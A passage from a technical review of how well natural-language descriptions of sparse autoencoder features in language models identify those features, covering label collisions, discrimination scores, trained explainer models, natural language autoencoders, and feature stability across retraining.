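McCann gives a total of 722 features, but the separate counts of 470 for Gemma and 277 for Pythia add up to 746 after removing one duplicate entry. The paper does not explain the difference of 24 features, which is about 3 percent of the total and too small to change the general picture.

A larger problem is that the study pools two models and many SAEs. Anyone looking for a feature usually knows its model and layer, which eliminates some collisions. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 sites. (McCann's text calls these layers, but in the accompanying table they are combinations of a layer and a component, such as the attention output.) If each site has its own SAE, then by the counting rule from the eight-feature example, a reader who knows both label and site has an 18/101 (18 percent) chance of finding the right feature, compared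 with 1 percent for the label alone. The fifteen most common labels together cover 326 features and 102 combinations of label and site, so knowing the site raises the success rate for these features from 5 percent to 31 percent.

That is a big improvement, but the reader is still wrong more than two times in three. Some groups do not shrink at all because all their features are at one site, as with the ten features labelled "she" and the nine labelled "he". Of the 106 labels used more than once, 46 appear in only one layer.

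The features are also far from a random sample. Marks and colleagues were looking for circuits, sets of features that together produce a particular behaviour. In one group of experiments on Pythia-70M, they took pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and estimated how much the model's preference for "is" or "are" would change if a feature's activation on one input were replaced with its activation on the other. They kept the features with large effects. All four tasks of this kind tested subject-verb agreement.

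In another experiment, Marks and colleagues built a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in its training data was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could rely on gender. The researchers inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and removed those, which nearly eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender. Features selected for tasks like these will have labels about plurals, verb forms, "he" and "she", and will share labels more often than features drawn at random from a dictionary.

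McCann's own breakdown by model supports this. The labels carry 80.9 percent of the bits needed for the Pythia features but only 61.8 percent for the Gemma features. McCann attributes the gap mainly to the annotators labelling more Gemma features from the same conceptual area. The result therefore depends heavily on how closely related the sampled features are.

The small sample has the opposite effect. The Pythia SAEs have 64 features for every dimension of the activation vector, so the labelled features are a very small part of their dictionaries. If every feature were labelled, "plural nouns" would probably have more than 101 members. It is hard to tell which of these two biases is larger, so 82.1 percent is not a sound estimate for whole dictionaries.

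Whether a label needs to single out one feature also depends on its purpose. In their summary of one circuit, Marks and colleagues group features by role, such as detecting the subject's number or promoting a verb form. A label that covers twenty features may suit such a summary, but it becomes a problem when someone later uses it as the name of one feature.

The study counts labels as the same only if their wording is identical, which understates the ambiguity. "Promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) count as three different labels, although few readers could say how the features differ. The label "plural nouns" also fits the 36 features labelled "plural animate nouns" and the 19 labelled "plural inanimate nouns".

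### Why a high score does not rule out a collision

A detection score usually doesn't depend on the other features in the dictionary, so a "plural nouns" feature gets the same score whether it is the only one with that label or one of 101.

McCann proves a narrower version of this. If two features have the same description and fire on exactly the same test texts, their detection scores are equal. The proof is correct, but no description of when these features fire could separate them on those texts. Better descriptions could fix only collisions between features that fire on different texts, and the simpler argument is enough for those.

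McCann proposes two remedies without testing either. The one that takes less work divides a description's detection score by the number of features that share the description. A perfect score for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would fall from 1 to 1/101. If every description in the collection had perfect detection, the average adjusted score would be 0.325, the same as the success rate for guessing. But this adjustment is easy to evade, because adding one arbitrary word to each description would make them all unique.

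The other remedy is the discrimination score. For a feature f, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the k features whose activity is most similar to f's. The similarity of two features is the number of texts on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each of these neighbours g, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f.
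3. Give a judge the description of f and ask how likely f is to fire on each text.
4. Compute the share of pairs in which the judge gives t⁺ the higher probability, and average this over the neighbours.

In symbols, with J for the judge's probability and E(f) for the description:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big[\,J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\,\big]$$

Suppose f fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour g fires on plural nouns in news reports. The table shows invented probabilities for four pairs of texts under two descriptions of f, with t⁺ first in each pair.

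| Pair | "plural nouns" | "plural nouns in algebra" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Share with t⁺ higher | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The judge can only guess with the first description, because both texts in every pair contain plural nouns. The same description might do very well against random excerpts. If a second neighbour fires on singular nouns in algebra, the judge could use "plural nouns" to get all four of those pairs right, and the description's discrimination score would rise to (0.50 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The score depends on which neighbours the test includes. McCann conjectures that different ways of choosing them would rank descriptions similarly, but has not checked this.

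The score also has practical problems. McCann estimates that, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. The formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that returned 0.9 for every text would score 0 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half would fix this. If two features always fire together, there are no pairs to test.

### Collisions among machine-written descriptions

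McCann did not measure machine-written descriptions but expects them to collide at least as often as the human labels, because automated methods also produce short noun phrases and work from fewer examples.

If a collision means two features with identical descriptions, collisions are probably rare. Boggust and colleagues measured descriptions from two common methods on features of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The median length was 55 characters for one method and 139 for the other, far longer than a brief noun phrase. They also had each method describe the same GPT-2 features several times, using different random samples of activating examples. The method with the longer descriptions never produced the same description twice. If two descriptions of one feature always differ in wording, descriptions of two similar features will too, but the different wording might not help a reader tell the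 features apart.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, searched the SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found more than 150 features whose descriptions mention coffee. Only three had exactly the same description, "references to coffee", and these were in layers 6, 19 and 29. The three respond differently to the same text about coffee, and the one in layer 29 responds to the string "coff" in any word.

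To test whether differences in wording help, they took the five coffee features in layer 18. For each description, they chose ten terms that should fit it better than the other four descriptions. For example, they chose "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for cafés and coffee culture, and "Pinot Noir" for drinks, particularly wine and coffee. They then measured how strongly all five features responded to each set of terms, after rescaling the activations to make the features comparable. If the descriptions identified their features, each set should have activated its own feature most. This happened for two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance.

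At least one of these failures comes from a poor description rather than a collision. The feature described as drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". It does not fire on the word "coffee" alone, so a test with isolated terms was bound to miss it. The sample is also tiny, with five features and fifty terms.

Two features in layer 27 are a clearer case. One has the description "sentences that discuss coffee experiences and related cultural practices", and the other "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Both respond similarly to "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only the first responds to "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". Nobody could infer this difference from the descriptions, even though their wording differs.

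Groups like this can form when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones. Some collisions may be harmless. If two features fire on the same texts and have nearly the same decoder direction, it may hardly matter which one a search returns. McCann also notes that a model might deliberately represent the same concept in several layers, in which case a shared label reflects a real property of the model. The coffee collision is not harmless in this way, since the features respond to different words.

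### Training a model to write sharper descriptions

A more specific description should fit fewer features. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write such descriptions from a feature's decoder direction, without any example texts. They add the direction to the language model's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt, and the model then writes the description.

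The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's existing descriptions. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four texts to match each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's strongest activation on any of the four. Further training teaches the first model to prefer the best candidate over a plausible one with a lower score. The researchers then repeat this stage with candidates from the improved model.

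The descriptions did become more useful for writing text that activates the feature. For each of 300 unseen features in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model wrote ten sentences from each description. With SAEExplainer's descriptions, 58.4 percent of the sentences activated the feature to more than half of its recorded maximum, compared with 33.9 percent for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 55.7 percent for descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a stronger model to write the descriptions therefore achieved most of the same gain over the default.

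He and colleagues then looked for collisions in a sample of 2,000 features from the same layer. For every pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions and the similarity of the two descriptions after an encoder had turned them into vectors. They called the tenth of pairs with the least similar directions "distant" and measured what share of these pairs had descriptions among the most similar tenth of all pairs. If the two similarities were unrelated, that share would be 10 percent.

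| Source of descriptions | Distant pairs with very similar descriptions | Mean description similarity, distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia, written by Claude | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

The default descriptions do worse than the 10 percent baseline, and one distant pair shows how broad they can be. Neuronpedia describes one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and the other as technical terms related to databases and software development. SAEExplainer describes the first as HTML and CSS elements, and the second as code that seeds and migrates databases. Breadth may not fully explain the result, because the pairs with the lowest cosine similarity have the most opposed directions, and features with opposed directions could have related meanings.

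These results are for features that should be easy to tell apart. Someone looking for one feature in a dictionary has the most trouble with its near neighbours, which the measure leaves out. He and colleagues count it as a success when similar features keep similar descriptions. They give one example of a near pair, which Neuronpedia describes as "Phrases indicating possession or ownership" and "Instances of the word 'have' in various forms and contexts". SAEExplainer ties the first to "has" and the second mainly to "have" and "had". If accurate, this distinction would help a reader choose between them, but one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

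Nothing in the training rewards distinguishing a feature from its neighbours. A candidate description gets a high score if its texts activate the target, even if they also activate twenty other features. Because only the strongest of the four activations counts, the procedure can favour a description of the feature's best trigger over one that covers its full range. He and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the number of candidates from two to ten. With more candidates, the descriptions became better at producing activating text but worse at helping a judge recognise the effect of amplifying the feature. They suspect the descriptions had become too narrow.

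### Making similar features share a description

Boggust and colleagues wanted features that do the same thing to have the same description, so that researchers could spot redundancy. They write descriptions as semantic regexes, which are built from a few kinds of element. A symbol is an exact string, a lexeme covers all the forms of a word, and a field covers a category of meaning, such as colours. A context can restrict any of these to a subject such as politics. For example, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` matches "expects to" and "expected to".

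Restricting the language in this way made descriptions shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, and more repeatable. In the trial that repeatedly sampled examples for five features in each layer of GPT-2 small, the semantic regexes for a feature were identical 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent and 0.0 percent for the two prose methods. In Gemma 2 2B, two features in different layers both fire on the token "Advertisement". Their prose descriptions differed ("the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers"), but their semantic regexes were the same.

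This change makes the descriptions worse by McCann's bit count, because two strings have become one. But the two prose descriptions only appeared to distinguish the features, and a reader could have wasted time looking for a difference between them. A bit count can therefore mislead when used to compare different styles of description. It works best when the same pattern always gets the same wording, which is far from true even of semantic regexes.

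The "discrimination metrics" that Boggust and colleagues report are detection, fuzzing and similar scores, which do not compare a feature with its neighbours as McCann's score would. Their user study comes closer to such a comparison. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features and asked them to write, for each feature, three phrases that would activate it and one near miss that would not. For nine of the 12 features, the gap in activation between the best phrase and the near miss was at least as large when the description was a semantic regex as when it was prose.

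One of the 12 features fires on variants of "expected to". Its prose description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore offered a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex did not include this misleading detail. Short descriptions caused a different problem for a feature that fires on days of the week in full sentences. Many participants who saw only the category wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The task tested whether people could find the limits of one feature, but they never had to choose between that feature and another with a similar description.

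## Starting from the description and finding the feature

We could directly test whether a description leads back to its feature by giving a search procedure only the description, having it rank every feature in the dictionary, and recording the correct feature's rank.

### The direct test

The test needs a procedure that takes a description t and gives every feature j a score s(j, t). If tᵢ describes feature i, the rank of i is one more than the number of features that score higher:

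$$r_i = 1 + \big|\{\,j : s(j, t_i) > s(i, t_i)\,\}\big|$$

Recall at k is the share of descriptions whose feature ranks in the top k. A random ranking of N features gives a recall of k/N. With 16,384 features, that is 0.006 percent at 1 and 0.06 percent at 10. If five descriptions give ranks of 1, 2, 7, 40 and 900, recall is 20 percent at 1 and 60 percent at 10. Because some features share a label, recall at 1 cannot exceed 32.5 percent for McCann's 722 features.

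A test of whether a feature can be found from its description has to use the features' activations or decoder directions, not the stored descriptions. Neuronpedia's search compares a query with the stored descriptions, so searching for a feature's own description would return that feature even if the description were wrong.

One way to find a feature from its description is to have a language model write texts that fit the description, then see which features activate on them. A single pass through the model and its SAE gives the activation of every feature, so ranking the whole dictionary takes little more compute than checking one feature. Raw activation is a poor score, though, because some features are strongly active on almost any text. The invented numbers below are for the description "plural nouns in algebra".

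| Feature | Mean activation on texts written from the description | Mean activation on ordinary text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns in algebra (the target) | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Plural nouns anywhere | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Punctuation | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The target comes last by raw activation and first by the difference.

This test has no well-known result on a full dictionary, and none of the studies below reports one. Researchers already have most of what they need to run it. He and colleagues wrote ten sentences from each description and measured the described feature's activation. The same passes through the model could have given them the activations of all its competitors. The coffee trial by Ronge and colleagues comes closest so far. It amounts to the direct test on a dictionary of five features, and its recall at 1 was two in five.

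### A hand-written rule for one feature

In a precursor to this approach, Bricken and colleagues used a formula instead of a description. They studied a feature of their one-layer model that fires on Arabic script. For each string s, they estimated how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in text generally, as log(P(s | Arabic script)/P(s)), and found that this number correlated well with the feature's activation.

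A rule like this makes the description exact, and no judge has to interpret it. But Bricken and colleagues started with the feature and wrote the rule to fit it. Their correlation supports the description, but it doesn't show that someone who began with "Arabic script" would have found this feature. To test that, we would correlate the rule with every feature in the dictionary and see which had the highest correlation. If the dictionary had split Arabic into several narrower features, the rule would correlate best with the one that had the widest coverage, even if the description was written for another. Few descriptions can be turned into a formula, because a concept like "anticipation" is harder to compute from the characters than script is.

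### Texts written from a label

Language models can produce test material for almost any description. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used them to build *AxBench*, a benchmark based on the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, two in the 2B model and two in the 9B model.

For each label, GPT-4o-mini wrote positive examples by responding to ordinary instructions and including the concept in its responses. The Gemma model wrote the negative examples in response to instructions unrelated to the concept. The evaluation set also had hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a label about river banks, a hard negative might be a text about a bank that lends money. A method's detection score for a text is the highest score it gives any token in that text.

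SAEs were not competitive at detection. One of the best methods was difference-in-means, which subtracts the model's average activation on the negative texts from its average on the positive texts and uses the resulting vector as a detector.

The benchmark also tests steering. A judge gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs again did worse than difference-in-means.

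These results are bad for anyone who hopes to use a label to find a feature that detects a concept, but they don't show why the labelled features do poorly. Difference-in-means learns from 144 texts, some written to fit the label and some written not to, whereas an SAE feature is chosen by its label alone. If the feature detects the concept poorly, the label may belong to the wrong feature when the dictionary contains a better one, or the dictionary may have no good feature for the concept. We can distinguish these cases by scoring every feature on the same texts. If another feature beats the labelled one, the search by label has gone wrong, but if no feature does well, better labels won't help.

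Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give some evidence that better choices exist. They ignored Neuronpedia's labels and matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A feature counts as present in a post if it fires on more than a certain fraction of the tokens, with the fraction chosen to give the best match. The match score is a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is:

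$$F1^c = \frac{2TP}{2TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives, π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference share, set to 0.001. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag, and a feature is present in 80 of these and in 20 others. Ordinary F1 is 160/(160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80. With the correction, w is about 10.1, and the score falls to 0.42. The formula treats the tag as if only one post in a thousand had it, so each false positive counts about ten times as much. Detection scores on balanced excerpts lack this kind of correction.

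With features and labels chosen this way, Jørgensen and Hansen report steering scores on the AxBench scale close to those of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still below those of prompting. This is only a partial rebuttal. They filtered the features by their effect on the output, kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair, whereas AxBench had to use whatever concepts the existing labels named. So some features match a concept well enough to steer with, but we can't conclude that an arbitrary label would lead to one.

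### Concepts known in advance

If we have texts known to contain a concept, we can use them to find the feature that best detects it, then read that feature's description. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this with 113 yes-or-no datasets and an SAE of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they took the 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, tested each one alone as a classifier, and had GPT-4o describe the best one. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

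The best feature for a dataset about Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the descriptions for "Italy" would miss this nearly perfect detector, while someone looking for scientific authors would find a feature that responds to something else. This is a guess, but many of the feature's strongest examples were probably Italian surnames in lists of authors, and GPT-4o described the authorship but not the nationality.

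Other descriptions were accurate but would still have misled a search. The best feature for whether a headline appeared during the Obama administration (AUC 0.782) fires on strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation. The best feature for telling ChatGPT's text from human text (AUC 0.82) fires mostly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the dataset and found that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A search from data can therefore return a feature unrelated to the concept if the concept happens to coincide with something else in the texts. The Italy feature could in principle have a similar problem, although its score of 0.989 makes a loose association unlikely.

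In other cases, a sensible search of the descriptions would have found the best feature. For example, the best feature for predicting whether a historical figure is male was described as references to female individuals. Kantamneni and colleagues present these as interesting cases and do not count how often the descriptions fit, so the study gives no rate of recovery.

One of their experiments did go from descriptions to features, on a very small scale. For three datasets, they took the eight features that differed most between the classes and asked another language model, o1, to rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. For sentences that contain "living room", o1 put "mentions of living rooms" first and objects and materials related to scientific experiments last. They then tested classifiers on altered data, which for the "living room" dataset was a French translation. On two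 of the three datasets, a classifier that used only o1's top-ranked feature had a slightly higher AUC than one that used all eight, with gains of 0.024 and 0.052. So the descriptions helped somewhat in choosing among eight candidates.

The living-room feature itself did badly in French, with an AUC of 0.64 on the translation compared with 0.99 on the English text. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. A description that mentions living rooms but not English would pick out the right feature in an English test and the wrong one in a French test. The result of a recovery test therefore depends on the language and style of its texts as well as on the description.

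All of this assumes that each concept has one right feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, drop that assumption. They worked with image models, for which large sets of human annotations exist, and compared two ways of matching an annotated attribute to SAE features. The simpler method takes the one feature with the best F1. The other builds a small group of features, as follows:

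1. Pick the feature that best matches the images with the attribute, using a score that can favour precision over recall.
2. Set aside the images it covers and pick the feature that best matches those that remain.
3. Count the group as active on an image if any of its features is active.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the group's F1.

Suppose four images show a bird with a striped belly. Feature A fires on the first two, and feature B fires on the other two and on one bird without stripes. A alone has an F1 of 0.67 and B alone has 0.57, but together they reach 0.89. In the study, groups of features consistently scored higher than single features. A recovery test that accepts only one feature as correct would count "striped belly" as a failure, even if it describes the pair well.

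Klotz and colleagues also found that a larger dictionary raises the best match score even when the SAE is untrained, because there are more candidates to choose from. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Studies that look for the best feature among 131,000 need a control like this.

As a second check, they made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid versus a striped belly, and tested whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Features from larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes. A feature can evidently be the best statistical match for a concept yet fail to respond when only that concept changes. These are image models, so the effect of dictionary size may differ in language models.

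### Turning text into a vector

One could also search without example texts, by turning the description itself into a vector and looking for the nearest decoder direction. This is easiest where text and the model's activations already share a space, as in CLIP, which maps images and captions to vectors in one space. *TEVI* (2026) cites earlier work by Rao and colleagues that named each feature of an SAE for CLIP after the concept whose text vector lay closest to its decoder direction. *TEVI* reverses the procedure and fixes the decoder directions to the text vectors of chosen concepts before training the rest of the SAE. Finding the direction from the name is then trivial, but the study has to test separately whether the feature fires on its assigned concept.

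*D-Scope* (2026) searches an existing feature dictionary for an image generator. It represents each feature by the average vector of the image patches that activate it most, compares a text query with these averages, and returns a single feature to steer with. A query can also be contrastive. For example, subtracting "dress" from "red dress" rules out a feature that responds mainly to the garment. This method does search from description to feature, but its queries describe what a user wants to see in an image. Testing recovery would require using the features' own descriptions as queries and counting how often each one returned its feature.

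Language models have no ready-made space of this kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which learns to translate activations into text and back. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description, usually several short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only this description and outputs a vector, which should match the original activation.

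Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then trained the two together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style.

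They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$FVE = 1 - \frac{E\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{E\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the mean activation. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. The first stage of training typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full procedure 0.6 to 0.8. English text can therefore capture most of the variance in activations.

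The information also seems to be in the meaning of the text. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which would be unlikely if the two models had developed a private code. But FVE measures the average distance between a reconstruction and its target, not how many other activations lie within that distance, so even an FVE of 0.8 can't be read as a recovery rate.

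### Neuronpedia's trial with feature labels

We can test an SAE feature by putting its label through an NLA's reconstructor and checking whether the output points in the feature's decoder direction. Lin and Chanin (2026) report trying this with Gemma 3 27B in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was "almost always very bad". They describe their experiments with SAE features as very unscientific and give no figures. They suspect a conceptual error in the method and suggest that the vectors may need to be brought closer to the space of the model's activations.

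Even a perfect label and a perfect reconstructor would probably give low cosine similarities, because the reconstructor has learned to output whole activations, while a decoder direction is only one component of an activation. If an activation is the sum of 100 equally strong features at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity with each of them is 1/√100 = 0.1. A vector that contains the right feature along with the other features usually present in a token's activation would therefore look like a poor match.

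The labels are also unlike anything in the reconstructor's training data. Each training example was several paragraphs about a particular token in a particular context, while a label such as "plural nouns" specifies neither. Some of the labels are presumably wrong too, as with the Italy feature.

A low similarity would not rule out recovery, however, because recovery depends on how the right feature ranks against the others. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.014. Among 262,144 random directions, the highest similarity with a given vector would usually be below 0.07. If the other features were random directions, the right one could come first with a similarity of only 0.1. But real features with related meanings would have much higher similarities than random directions, and features that resemble the average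 activation would score well for every label. Subtracting the reconstructor's output for a neutral text might correct for the second problem. The post reports only the match with the feature's own direction, so the ranking is unknown.

Lin and Chanin had more success in the opposite direction. They gave the verbalizer a decoder direction instead of an activation, and for some features it wrote a passable description. Using a text encoder to compare this description with the feature's existing label worked "okay" as a score, and slightly better when they used only the description's last paragraph, which in these NLAs tends to describe the token itself. They acknowledge that it is unclear why the verbalizer works on decoder directions, since it was trained on whole activations.

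### From the direction to the label

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically for this in *SAEVerbalizer*. They added each decoder direction at the layer it came from and trained only the later layers. The method closely resembles SAEExplainer, which He and colleagues developed independently, but Meng and Guo's team trained their models only to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions.

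A judge then compares each new description with the one on Neuronpedia and decides whether they agree. The main test used features whose existing descriptions had passed a strict quality filter. For Gemma 3 27B, the results were as follows:

| Layer | Training examples | Agreement on strictly filtered features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 (no fine-tuning) | 1.2% |
| 16 | 24,000 | 50.6% |
| 16 | 48,000 | 56.1% |
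| 53 | 24,000 | 24.5% |

The features were absent from training, so the decoder direction alone evidently contains much of the information in the description. With the same amount of training data, agreement was about half as high at layer 53 as at layer 16. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer layers remain to process a direction added late, but each layer also has its own SAE, and the layer 53 features may be harder to describe.

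A description can match a feature's label and still not be enough to recover the feature. A model that wrote "plural nouns" for all of McCann's features with that label would agree with the reference every time without distinguishing between them. Some of the outputs in *SAEVerbalizer* have the same problem. The model described one feature as "recent events and time" and another as "recent events", although the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was only 0.178. For "lessons learned" and "lessons", it was 0.090. A reader given one of these descriptions would have to choose between features with almost unrelated directions.

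A description that disagrees with the reference can also be the better one. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model described it as "forever". The feature consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever", so the new description fits the evidence better. Meng and colleagues caution that matching a reference description does not prove a new one correct, since the references are only inferred from examples.

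We could use a model of this kind for the direct test. Besides writing one description for each direction, it assigns a probability to every possible description. We could take a feature's existing description t, compute log P(t | dⱼ) for each decoder direction dⱼ in the dictionary, and rank the features by the result. This would take one short pass per feature and need no example texts. It would also penalise vague descriptions, because many directions would give them a high probability. The test would need features, and preferably a whole dictionary, that the model had not been trained on.

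In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe causal computations in words. Meng and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that models can learn to describe internal states. The method goes from the model's internals to text, so its success would likewise not show whether the text can be used to find the right internals.

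### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even if a description led back to its feature every time, it could still be a false account of what the feature does. They are criticizing the NLA, but their argument applies to any test that scores a text by whether it picks out the right state.

They call an explanation faithful if the role it gives a state is the one the state plays in producing the output. One of their examples describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second explains what it is for. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating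 the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector, because the score measures distance between vectors.

A description can be true without showing how the model uses what it describes. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first shows how Texas enters the computation. Šekrst and Geld offer this case as an idealisation and concede that a real reconstructor would not treat the two phrases identically.

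Changing what a description claims can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description written while Claude Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet, changed its references to a rabbit into references to a mouse, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation made it stop rhyming on "rabbit" about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The resulting vector made the model give odd numbers more often, and did so more effectively than a random vector.

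Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word selects a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation in that region. This shows that the word designates a state with some causal influence on the output. The state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain answers, any of which could respond to the edit in the same way. The reply seems right. The evidence about the state's role comes from the change in the model's behaviour, which the reconstruction score does not include.

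An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues bears on how far real NLAs have this problem. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured the increase in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the context raised it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest. They add that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the pressure towards accuracy "is simply not there".

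That last step goes too far. If true claims help more than false ones, there is some pressure towards accuracy, even if it is too weak to reduce the number of errors. Over training, the descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts that the researchers knew independently, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent on a classification task. The deleted claims were all about the input text, not the model's reasoning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about false accounts of what a state does.

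Another result from the same work fits the argument better. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the descriptions rewritten to be coherent, which included removing contradictory claims, the FVE dropped substantially. A text with contradictory claims could therefore help the reconstructor more than a cleaned-up version. But the rewriting may also have removed true details, so the drop is suggestive at best.

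A sharper test would use states whose role is already known from intervention. In the Dallas example, researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". For each such state, we could write two descriptions with the same identifying details and nearly the same wording, one giving the true role and one a false role, and compare their reconstruction errors. If the false descriptions gave errors as low as the true ones, the argument would hold for actual reconstructors as well as idealised ones.

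The argument implies that even a perfect result on the direct test would not show what an SAE feature does. The description "fires on 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" might pick out exactly one feature out of a million, and we still wouldn't know whether that feature softens bad news, predicts an apology or has no effect on the output.

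## Do retrained and resized autoencoders find the same features?

Every test so far has used a fixed dictionary. But a feature's index and decoder direction come from a single SAE, with one dictionary size and one set of random starting weights. If a second SAE trained on the same activations has no such feature, the description still fits an entry in the first dictionary, but it is unlikely to describe a fixed unit of the language model, because the model was the same for both SAEs.

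Many researchers have hoped that SAEs would find a set of features that is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such features canonical units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Retraining an SAE tests uniqueness, and changing the size of its dictionary mainly tests completeness and atomicity.

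### Matching features between training runs

Two SAEs can contain the same features in a different order, so researchers have to pair the features before comparing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. The table shows invented cosine similarities between the three features of run A and the three of run B.

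| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A1 and A2 are both closest to B1, but only one of them can be paired with it. The best pairing puts A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average cosine similarity of (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40)/3 = 0.68. If a similarity of at least 0.7 counts as a match, two of the three features recur.

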